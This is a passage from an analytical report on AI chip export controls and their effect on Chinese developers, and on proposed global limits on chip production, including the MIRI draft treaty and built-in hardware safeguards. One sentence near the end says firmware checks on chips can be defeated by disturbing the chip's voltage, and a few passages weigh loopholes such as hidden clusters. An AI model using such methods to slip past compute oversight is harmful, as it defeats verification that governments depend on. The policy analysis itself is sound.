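The controls affected Biren most directly. It presented the BR100, with 77 billion transistors, in August 2022, two months before the new controls. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Biren then tried to slow their designs to get below the limits. Biren lowered the chip's published connection speed from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second. BIS put Biren on the Entity List anyway in October 2023. Biren's prospectus reports 2024 revenue of 337 million yuan, about $47 million, which is low for a company that had shown a finished flagship chip two years earlier.

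ByteDance, TikTok's owner, started later. In June 2024, Reuters reported that it was designing a 5-nanometre chip with Broadcom for TSMC to make. In February 2026, Reuters reported that it was negotiating with Samsung instead and hoped to have samples by the end of March. According to that report, it planned to make at least 100,000 chips that year and eventually up to 350,000. ByteDance called the report inaccurate. In November, the Financial Times named ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit, Kunlun, as Samsung customers affected by the new rule. As 박 notes, the rule has not stopped every chip for these companies, and nobody has confirmed how many it did stop.

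The limits now also cover quite old technology. Even the Hanguang 800 and the first Kunlun would fall under the presumption, because their manufacturing processes count as part of the 16/14-nanometre generation.

### What they used instead

For large developers, the easiest substitute was a foreign chip just below the export limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but had less than half its bandwidth between chips. According to DeepSeek's technical report from December 2024, its programmers adapted to the lower bandwidth by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for communication and arranging the training so that the chips exchanged data while they calculated. This took a lot of engineering and left fewer units for arithmetic, but DeepSeek did not need a new chip.

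The H20, which replaced the H800 in China, suits some work much better than its low processing score suggests. Its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is 296 trillion operations per second, 15 percent of the H100's, but its memory bandwidth is higher, at 4 terabytes per second compared with the H100's 3.35. By the roofline model, a program that does 100 operations per byte runs at 335 trillion operations per second on an H100 and 296 trillion on an H20, or 88 percent as fast. The H20 is therefore a good substitute for the H100 in generating text but a poor one in training, which does far more operations per byte.

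Huawei became the main domestic supplier. Baidu had its own chip programme but still bought off the shelf, ordering 1,600 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in 2023 for about 450 million yuan, according to Reuters. In 2025, Baidu announced a cluster of 30,000 of its own Kunlun P800 chips. Alibaba also moved toward its own designs. A Chinese state television report in September 2025 showed contracts for a data centre in western China with 22,832 domestic accelerators, of which 16,384 came from Alibaba and 1,328 from Biren.

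Without TSMC or Samsung, Chinese chip designers need a domestic foundry, usually SMIC, China's largest. Huawei released its first phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in August 2023, almost three years after TSMC's last lawful shipment to Huawei in September 2020. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Alibaba was testing an inference chip made in a Chinese factory, whereas TSMC had made an earlier one.

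A developer could also redesign its chip for an older process. TSMC could still make a chip like Google's first TPU, a 28-nanometre design without HBM, for a Chinese customer. But that TPU did 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so a developer would need more than 20 of them to match one H100's peak 8-bit speed. Better engineering could narrow the gap, but not by enough to make such a chip attractive for large language models.

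For years, Chinese developers could lawfully rent chips abroad that they could not import. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs in Malaysia.

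The November rule restricts this option. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million in one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so about 760 H100s or 330 B200s would reach it. ByteDance's reported plan was more than 100 times the threshold. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more than the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems are exempt, which matters to ByteDance because its main products depend on them.

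The rule seems to have changed some companies' plans within days. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, gave up a contract to rent Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Indonesia, and that Alibaba was using its own chips more.

### What the case shows about custom chips

China's experience is a poor test of the lead-time argument's fourth premise, that restricting custom chips has little effect at first. The 2022 controls restricted finished chips and foundry orders at the same time, so either restriction could have caused most of the damage to Chinese developers.

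Export controls restricted only the chips Huawei designed itself for three months, between the rules of May and August 2020. That period is too short to show any effect, because TSMC takes longer than three months to fill an order and Huawei had chips in stock. Later evidence is more informative, although it concerns phones. The United States licensed Qualcomm to sell 4G processors to Huawei, which used them in its flagship phones until SMIC could make Huawei's own design. These off-the-shelf chips let Huawei keep selling the phones, but without 5G.

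The large internet companies' experience from 2022 to 2025 also fits the third premise, that existing chips are good enough to start on. They used the H800 and then the H20 for much of their work while they could buy them. DeepSeek developed well-known models without a chip of its own. A custom chip would have helped these companies mainly by being faster than the permitted Nvidia chips, but the performance limits on Nvidia's chips also kept foreign foundries from making a faster one for them.

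The current rules distinguish more clearly between buying AI chips and having them made. China can apply to buy H200s, but the January policy could hardly apply to a chip designed for one Chinese developer. The policy requires that a chip already be on sale in the United States, and it caps shipments to China at half of American shipments, which would be zero for such a chip. If BIS grants licences and Beijing lets companies use them, Chinese developers will have powerful off-the-shelf chips and almost no access to foreign foundries for advanced designs of their own. That situation has barely begun, but it would test the fourth premise much better than anything so far.

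That premise concerns only chips that do not yet exist, a limit already evident with the November rule. A company with a chip in production at Samsung or TSMC loses supply as soon as shipments stop. Moving the design to SMIC requires a new layout, new masks and usually two more factory runs. At TSMC's usual pace, this would take well over a year, even if SMIC had spare capacity.

SMIC probably doesn't have much spare capacity. If it uses wafers for a custom ByteDance chip, it has fewer for Huawei's off-the-shelf chips. A new design then adds to China's total computing power only if it gets more work out of each wafer than the design it displaces. The supply of wafers and HBM therefore matters more than the number of companies allowed to design chips.

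### Have the controls slowed China or strengthened its suppliers?

DeepSeek provides some of the best evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was its problem and that money never had been. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, returned to Nvidia's for training, and released its next model late as a result. Tencent, another large Chinese developer, now expects its Hunyuan model to be delayed, according to Radar Digital.

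SemiAnalysis found in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix system had almost twice the computing power of an Nvidia GB200 rack but used about four times as much electricity. China can build more power plants, but it is short of chips, and each CloudMatrix system needs 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 GPUs in the Nvidia rack. Huawei supplied only 2.9 percent of the AI computing power shipped worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. Even that share overstates what Chinese foundries could make, because Huawei obtained millions of TSMC-made dies in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the controls, according to the House Select Committee on China.

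American officials may still have underestimated Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei shipped about 165,000 chips in the last quarter of 2025 alone, if all the computing power it shipped came from Ascend 910Cs, each with about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100. Some of those chips may have come from stock.

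Some people think the controls speed up domestic supply by giving Chinese chipmakers customers, and with them money and a reason to fix their software. They argue that while Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best GPUs, they had little reason to try a slower domestic chip with immature software. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years, and he called the controls a failure. Huang has an interest in selling more chips, but his Chinese rivals' financial results support part of his claim. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer that has been on the Entity List since December 2022, reported revenue of 2.88 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier.

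This is strong evidence that demand for Chinese chips has grown, but weaker evidence that developers have more computing power. Suppose developers get 95 units of computing power from abroad and 5 from domestic suppliers. If controls cut the foreign supply to 40 and domestic supply quadruples to 20, developers have 40 percent less computing power. Some of the domestic growth would have happened without the controls, since the Chinese government set up its large chip investment fund in 2014, well before they began.

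So far the evidence suggests that the controls have slowed China's growth in computing power and helped its domestic suppliers. How long the slowdown lasts depends largely on chipmaking equipment. SMIC has no EUV machines, so its 7-nanometre process needs extra steps, which tends to leave fewer working chips on each wafer. If China learns to make these machines and enough HBM, demand created by the controls could support a much larger industry. The stalled H200 sales suggest that part of this demand would remain even if the United States lifted its restrictions, because Beijing now has domestic suppliers to protect.

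## Proposed limits on AI chip production

Export controls keep AI chips from particular countries and companies, but some researchers propose limits that would apply everywhere, to stop AI from becoming dangerously capable. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. They want the United States, China and as many other states as possible to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last for decades, and they accept that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

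### The chip rules in the MIRI draft

Under the draft, companies could keep making AI chips. Inspectors would track each new chip from the manufacture of its processor and memory to its installation in a declared data centre. If they couldn't do this at a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but not to countries outside the agreement.

The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter. Any transfer, even between members, would need the consent of every state on an executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues propose this because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can supply a country long after that country leaves the agreement. The council could also cap yearly chip production at enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth.

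Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a declared data centre. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals. Owners of larger clusters would have 120 days to place them under monitoring, but would still own the chips and could use them remotely.

The number 16 is consistent with the draft's limits on training. Inspectors would have to approve training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and larger runs would be illegal. At peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. If they ran at 57.8 percent of peak, as Google's chips did when it trained PaLM, they would take about three and a half years to reach 10²⁴.

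A developer with a new algorithm would face other rules first. Training runs above 10²² operations could use only methods on an approved list. The draft also restricts research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, designing more efficient AI chips, and improving how AI chips are manufactured. An international body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check such rules and treats chip design as only a possible part of them.

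If the restrictions cover chip design, they would stop both Nvidia's next GPU and Google's next TPU, but foundries could keep making the current models. The draft would therefore limit new designs more tightly than production, and it would treat custom and off-the-shelf chips alike.

### A ban on all new AI chips

Scher and colleagues also discuss banning the production of all new AI chips if governments can't monitor production or prevent smuggling. Three of them had already described such a ban, which they call a chip production moratorium, in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). Its main attraction is that rival states would only have to check that factories were not making advanced AI chips, which is much easier than checking what millions of chips are calculating. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for verifiably shutting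 down a factory as ready, but inspections inside working factories as still needing significant development.

The draft treaty allows AI chip production, mainly because a ban would give up the benefits of new chips in permitted uses, such as running existing AI models. A ban would still require some inspections, since many factories that make AI chips also make phone chips. The right to make and own AI chips is also one of the draft's incentives for countries to join.

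A more drastic version would also destroy existing chips. This would lengthen the breakout time (how long a country needs to build superintelligence after deciding to break the agreement), because the country would first have to learn to make chips. Scher and colleagues think this could take a decade or more, but they doubt the extra time is worth losing all AI chips as long as monitoring remains feasible.

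Barnett and colleagues suggest that a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without controls on existing chips or research. That seems optimistic. *The Closing Window* estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, at the low end. At that rate, the same chips could do 243 times as much after five years. Even if two-fifths of them had failed by then, the rest could do about 146 times as much as the whole stock can today. The claim is more plausible if a shortage of chips also slows research, but researchers developed the transformer on a single machine with eight GPUs.

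### Three limits compared

The hardware that a developer with a new algorithm could still use depends heavily on what governments restrict. The table compares three hypothetical limits. The first bans new custom designs but allows the production of existing ones. The second bans all new AI accelerators. The third and strictest also controls the use of chips already installed, and applies the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitoring. The table assumes that each limit takes effect immediately, that everyone obeys it, and that a tenth of existing chips fail each year.

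| Limit | After six months | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New custom designs | Existing chips and new GPUs | Existing chips and newer GPUs | Much newer GPUs, but no custom chip for the algorithm |
| All new accelerators | 95% of today's stock | 81% of today's stock | 59% of today's stock |
| All new accelerators, and use of the stock | 16 H100-equivalents, or more with approval | The same, on older chips | The same, if enough working chips remain |

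A ban on new custom designs would have almost no effect on a developer for the first two years. A chip started on the day of the ban and built on Jalapeño's schedule would have reached its first data centre after 22 months and volume after 34. The developer could lose a real advantage in the ban's remaining years, but only if no GPU company built a chip for the same algorithm. Nvidia and AMD would have good reason to build one if the algorithm were popular. The ban would mainly hurt a company whose algorithm was secret or wanted by few others.

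A ban that also stopped production of existing custom chips would have a much faster effect, since Google and Amazon supplied about a quarter of new AI computing power at the end of 2025. TSMC could use the freed capacity for GPUs, but these would take four to six months to arrive.

Under a ban on all new accelerators, developers would lose far more computing power from the end of growth than from chip failures. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, 100 units today would become 1,000. Under a ban, chip failures would leave 81, about 8 percent of that total. A newcomer might struggle to get even a small share of the remaining chips, because large developers hold many of them on long contracts. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power this way, according to Epoch AI.

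Under the strictest limit, a developer could still invent and test an algorithm. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, estimates that training its larger model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which 16 H100s could do in 24 minutes at peak speed. But the developer would need permission to train a large modern model with a new algorithm, and under the MIRI draft it could get permission only if the method was on the approved list.

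### The stock example

Suppose the world has 100 identical accelerators and a tenth of those still working fail each year. After two years, 100 × 0.9² = 81 are left, and after five years, 100 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 59.

Suppose a chip designed for a new algorithm runs it five times as efficiently as the old chips. Twenty of these chips would do as much of this work as the original 100. The table shows the total capacity for the new algorithm if 20 new chips arrive after two years. It also shows the result for a chip that is 1.4 times as efficient, which is close to the advantage in the earlier break-even example.

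| Chips available after two years | Custom chip 5 times as efficient | Custom chip 1.4 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 81 old chips | 81 | 81 |
| 81 old chips and 20 more of the same kind | 101 | 101 |
| 81 old chips and 20 custom chips | 181 | 109 |

If the custom chip is five times as efficient, a ban on custom chips reduces capacity from 181 to 101, or by 44 percent, and a ban on all new accelerators reduces it by 55 percent. If the custom chip is 1.4 times as efficient, the custom-chip ban reduces capacity by only 7 percent. This supports the condition in the fourth premise of the lead-time argument that a developer loses much only if a dedicated chip is much better.

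The failure rate of 10 percent is only an illustration. At 5 percent a year, 77 chips would remain after five years, and at 20 percent only 33. Companies now retire many working accelerators because newer ones are cheaper to run. Under a ban there would be no newer ones to buy, so companies would probably keep the old ones until those failed. Better software could also offset several years of losses. Li's figures imply that each unit of peak computing power did 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. After one more year of such gains, the 81 chips would do as much agent work as 146 did before.

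### Lead time as a warning

A slow supply chain could give governments warning. A developer can design a chip in private, but manufacturing it requires a foundry, memory and advanced packaging, all of which come from very few companies. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider it feasible to track every new AI chip. They also believe nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex.

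A government with access to suppliers' order books could learn of a new chip long before it is deployed. It could have learned of Jalapeño by tape-out at the latest, 13 months before the chip's planned first deployment and about two years before the forecast date for volume. AI tools would shorten this warning only slightly, because they mainly speed up the design work before the factory order.

A country that wanted to avoid these suppliers would need its own. Even TSMC, with all its experience, takes two to four years to build a new factory. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the whole supply chain. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors could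 spot an attempt by looking for factory construction in satellite images and for undeclared purchases of chipmaking machines and materials. At declared factories, they could check the building against its plans for secret rooms and measure output with instruments on the machines.

This argument is strong for large numbers of chips, but small batches are harder to detect. A wafer holds about 60 dies the size of Taalas's HC1, so a batch of 25 wafers holds about 1,500. If half of them worked and each matched an H100, the batch would supply nearly 50 times the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. TSMC is increasing production towards 180,000 3-nanometre wafers a month, so inspectors would need accurate records of every batch. They would also need to know what each chip was for. The same problem led to the presumption in the American foundry rule.

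Lead time also gives no warning of a new algorithm that runs on existing chips. A government watching factory orders would have seen nothing unusual when the transformer was introduced, yet Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it alone cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

Companies and states would have time to prepare for the limits too. *The Closing Window* warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips first. If AI computing power grows tenfold in two years, it grows about 3.2-fold in one, so a ban announced a year ahead would freeze a stock more than three times as large as on the day of the announcement, even without stockpiling.

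### Existing and consumer hardware

A limit on custom chips has little effect while developers can use GPUs and rented TPUs. A stronger version of this argument is that ordinary computers may be enough, in which case limits on accelerators would also have little effect.

That version had some experimental support in 2022. A few years earlier, researchers led by Anshumali Shrivastava at Rice University had developed SLIDE, a training method for ordinary processors (CPUs). In many neural networks, most neurons output zero for any given input, but the usual method calculates all of them anyway. SLIDE sorts the neurons into tables by their weights. For each input, it looks up the neurons most likely to respond, then calculates and updates only those. It does much less arithmetic but fetches scattered data from memory, which suits CPUs better than GPUs.

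On a task with 670,000 possible product labels, SLIDE on a 44-core CPU trained a network 3.5 times as fast as an Nvidia V100 GPU running the usual method. A later version, developed with Intel, was up to seven times as fast. Shrivastava's start-up, ThirdAI, later trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on CPUs. If such results had held for AI in general, export controls on accelerators would not have covered the hardware that developers could use instead, including existing supercomputers and second-hand servers.

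The method did not spread to leading AI models. It works well only when few neurons respond to each input, as in the product task. The CPUs in the experiment were also no cheaper than the GPU, and GPUs improved quickly. An H100's peak 16-bit speed is about eight times a V100's, which would cancel a sevenfold lead unless CPUs improved too.

SLIDE's idea of computing only the part of a network that an input needs did succeed in a form that suits accelerators. A mixture-of-experts model runs each token through only a few large blocks of its network, and each block uses ordinary matrix multiplication.

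These models have also made consumer hardware more useful for inference. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) finds that some desktop devices and servers now have at least 128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a large mixture-of-experts model, with a bandwidth of 250 gigabytes to 1.2 terabytes per second. For example, a model with 120 billion 4-bit weights takes up 60 gigabytes. If it uses 5 billion of them for each token, the device must read 2.5 gigabytes per token, so a bandwidth of 250 gigabytes per second allows at most 100 tokens per second, which is fast enough for one user.

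Training is much harder on consumer computers. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes AI chips as tens to thousands of times faster than consumer CPUs at AI work. According to *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, although a few can run the trained model.

Better algorithms could eventually let consumer hardware train dangerous models. Suppose that training such a model takes 10²⁶ operations today. If the requirement falls to a third each year, it will drop to 10²² in a little over eight years, and 16 H100s can perform that many operations in a week. At the highest rate in *The Closing Window*, a factor of 60 a year, the same drop would take just over two years. The paper concludes that if one consumer GPU could train such a model, controls on computing power would probably be infeasible.

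The argument currently holds for limits on custom chips but not for limits on all accelerators. A developer that loses access to a custom chip can usually move to GPUs with modest losses. A developer that loses access to all accelerators can still run many existing models but can't train a competitive new one.

### Deciding what counts as an AI chip

Any limit on AI chip production needs to define which chips it covers. Scher and colleagues say inspectors could currently recognise AI chips by features such as large amounts of HBM and special circuits for matrix multiplication. But some accelerators have no HBM. The HC1 stores its model in its own circuits, and *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) describes the HTX301, an inference chip that uses ordinary memory and needs no advanced packaging. If the limit applied only to chips with HBM, designers would have a strong reason to avoid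 HBM.

No sharp line separates AI chips from others, so the draft limits the total speed of a cluster that could train or run AI. This is harder to evade, but it favours chips with low arithmetic speed and high memory bandwidth. The table shows how many chips of three kinds would fit within the limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Number within the limit | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
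| H100 | 16 | 54 terabytes per second |
| H20 | 107 | 428 terabytes per second |
| HTX301 | 4,304 | 439 terabytes per second |

Bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip can generate text, so an unmonitored cluster of H20s or HTX301s could produce up to about eight times as much text as the 16 H100s. The HTX301s would fill 538 cards and cost roughly $10 million, at about $19,000 per card.

This weakness matters less for the draft's main aim of preventing large training runs, which are usually limited by arithmetic speed. It would matter more if existing models became dangerous to run. *The Closing Window* mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters in response to training spread over many small sites. A cap of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, would allow only two HTX301 cards. But ordinary servers also have a lot of memory, so inspectors would again have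 to decide which machines count as AI hardware.

### Safeguards built into chips

Governments could allow more AI work if they could use the chips themselves to verify what work was being done. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a small processor that checks an accelerator's work against agreed rules, inside an enclosure that shows signs of tampering or disables the chip in response. For example, the processor could count the operations in a training run without revealing the model to inspectors.

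These chips have the same long lead times as any other new design. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add the safeguards to all leading accelerators, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the new chips make older ones useless for frontier development:

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at best, and 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at worst

The lead time begins when manufacturers start serious work. If they had started when the study appeared in April 2025, they would finish between about the end of 2028 and early 2033, but the study's target for large-scale use is 2027.

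Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the design estimate is rough, because Nvidia does not publish its schedules. The replacement estimate is better supported because it comes from Epoch AI's data on earlier GPU generations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives a similar total for chips that measure their own computing: 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread. This is weak confirmation, because Ansari's figures come from an earlier study that Aarne led.

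Both estimates assume that companies keep making large numbers of new chips. The old chips still exist after four years, but the new ones far outnumber them. A ban on new accelerators would therefore stop built-in safeguards from spreading. If production only replaced the 10 percent of chips that failed each year, 41 percent of the stock would have safeguards after five years, and it would take about six and a half years to pass half. A government that wanted both a small stock and built-in safeguards would have to wait longer for the safeguards.

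Modifying existing accelerators could save time. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a part such as the network card, which controls the data that passes between chips. Scher and colleagues hope that such retrofits could take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. New firmware or ordinary software would be quicker still but easier to defeat. An attacker can sometimes get past the check on firmware by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment.

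*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows at least two years for developing and testing chips that can run models but can't practically train them, and more for producing them in useful numbers. Until these chips exist, the draft relies on inspectors in data centres, and on switching chips off when the inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing.

### Cost, concentration and feasibility

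A production ban would be expensive. AI products will take an estimated 86 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027, so TSMC would have to find other customers for most of those wafers. Supporters reply that consumers would hardly suffer, since factories could keep making phones and computers. Consumers might even benefit from the extra wafers and memory. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* reports that Apple stopped selling its Mac Studio desktop with more than 96 gigabytes of memory during the 2026 memory shortage. But a ban that made such machines plentiful again would also increase the amount of unmonitored hardware that can run large models.

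A limit on custom chips would cost less, but it would strengthen Nvidia, which already supplies about two-thirds of new AI computing power. Developers could no longer use the prospect of their own chips to bargain for lower prices. AMD's GPUs and existing TPU designs would provide some competition, though the TPUs would fall further behind with each new generation of GPUs.

Supplier concentration makes production limits possible, but it may not last. Ansari warns that it could last only about as long as it takes to develop built-in safeguards. China is already building its own supply chain, partly because of export controls. The draft's strict rules on chipmaking machines should slow the spread of factories, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect a secret factory to be easier to find than a secret data centre. Both points depend on China's cooperation, and China would have to accept limits on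 an industry it has spent years building.

Chips that companies have already sold are the most serious obstacle to enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and they estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they can find clusters of 1,000. At 57.8 percent of peak speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three weeks.

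Strict control of new production would at least stop owners from replacing hidden chips that fail. At a failure rate of 10 percent a year, 1,000 hidden H100s would fall to 590 in five years. But if algorithms improved threefold each year, those 590 would be more useful than the original 1,000 had been in their first few months. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too, although they call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea".

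*The Closing Window*'s proposal for research is also harder to enforce than its proposal for factories. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work, and governments would protect whistleblowers, but a small group with ordinary computers could still escape notice. The paper therefore recommends acting early, while dangerous training still needs large clusters. Tracking new chips would cost relatively little today, and a government could do it before deciding whether it wanted a halt.
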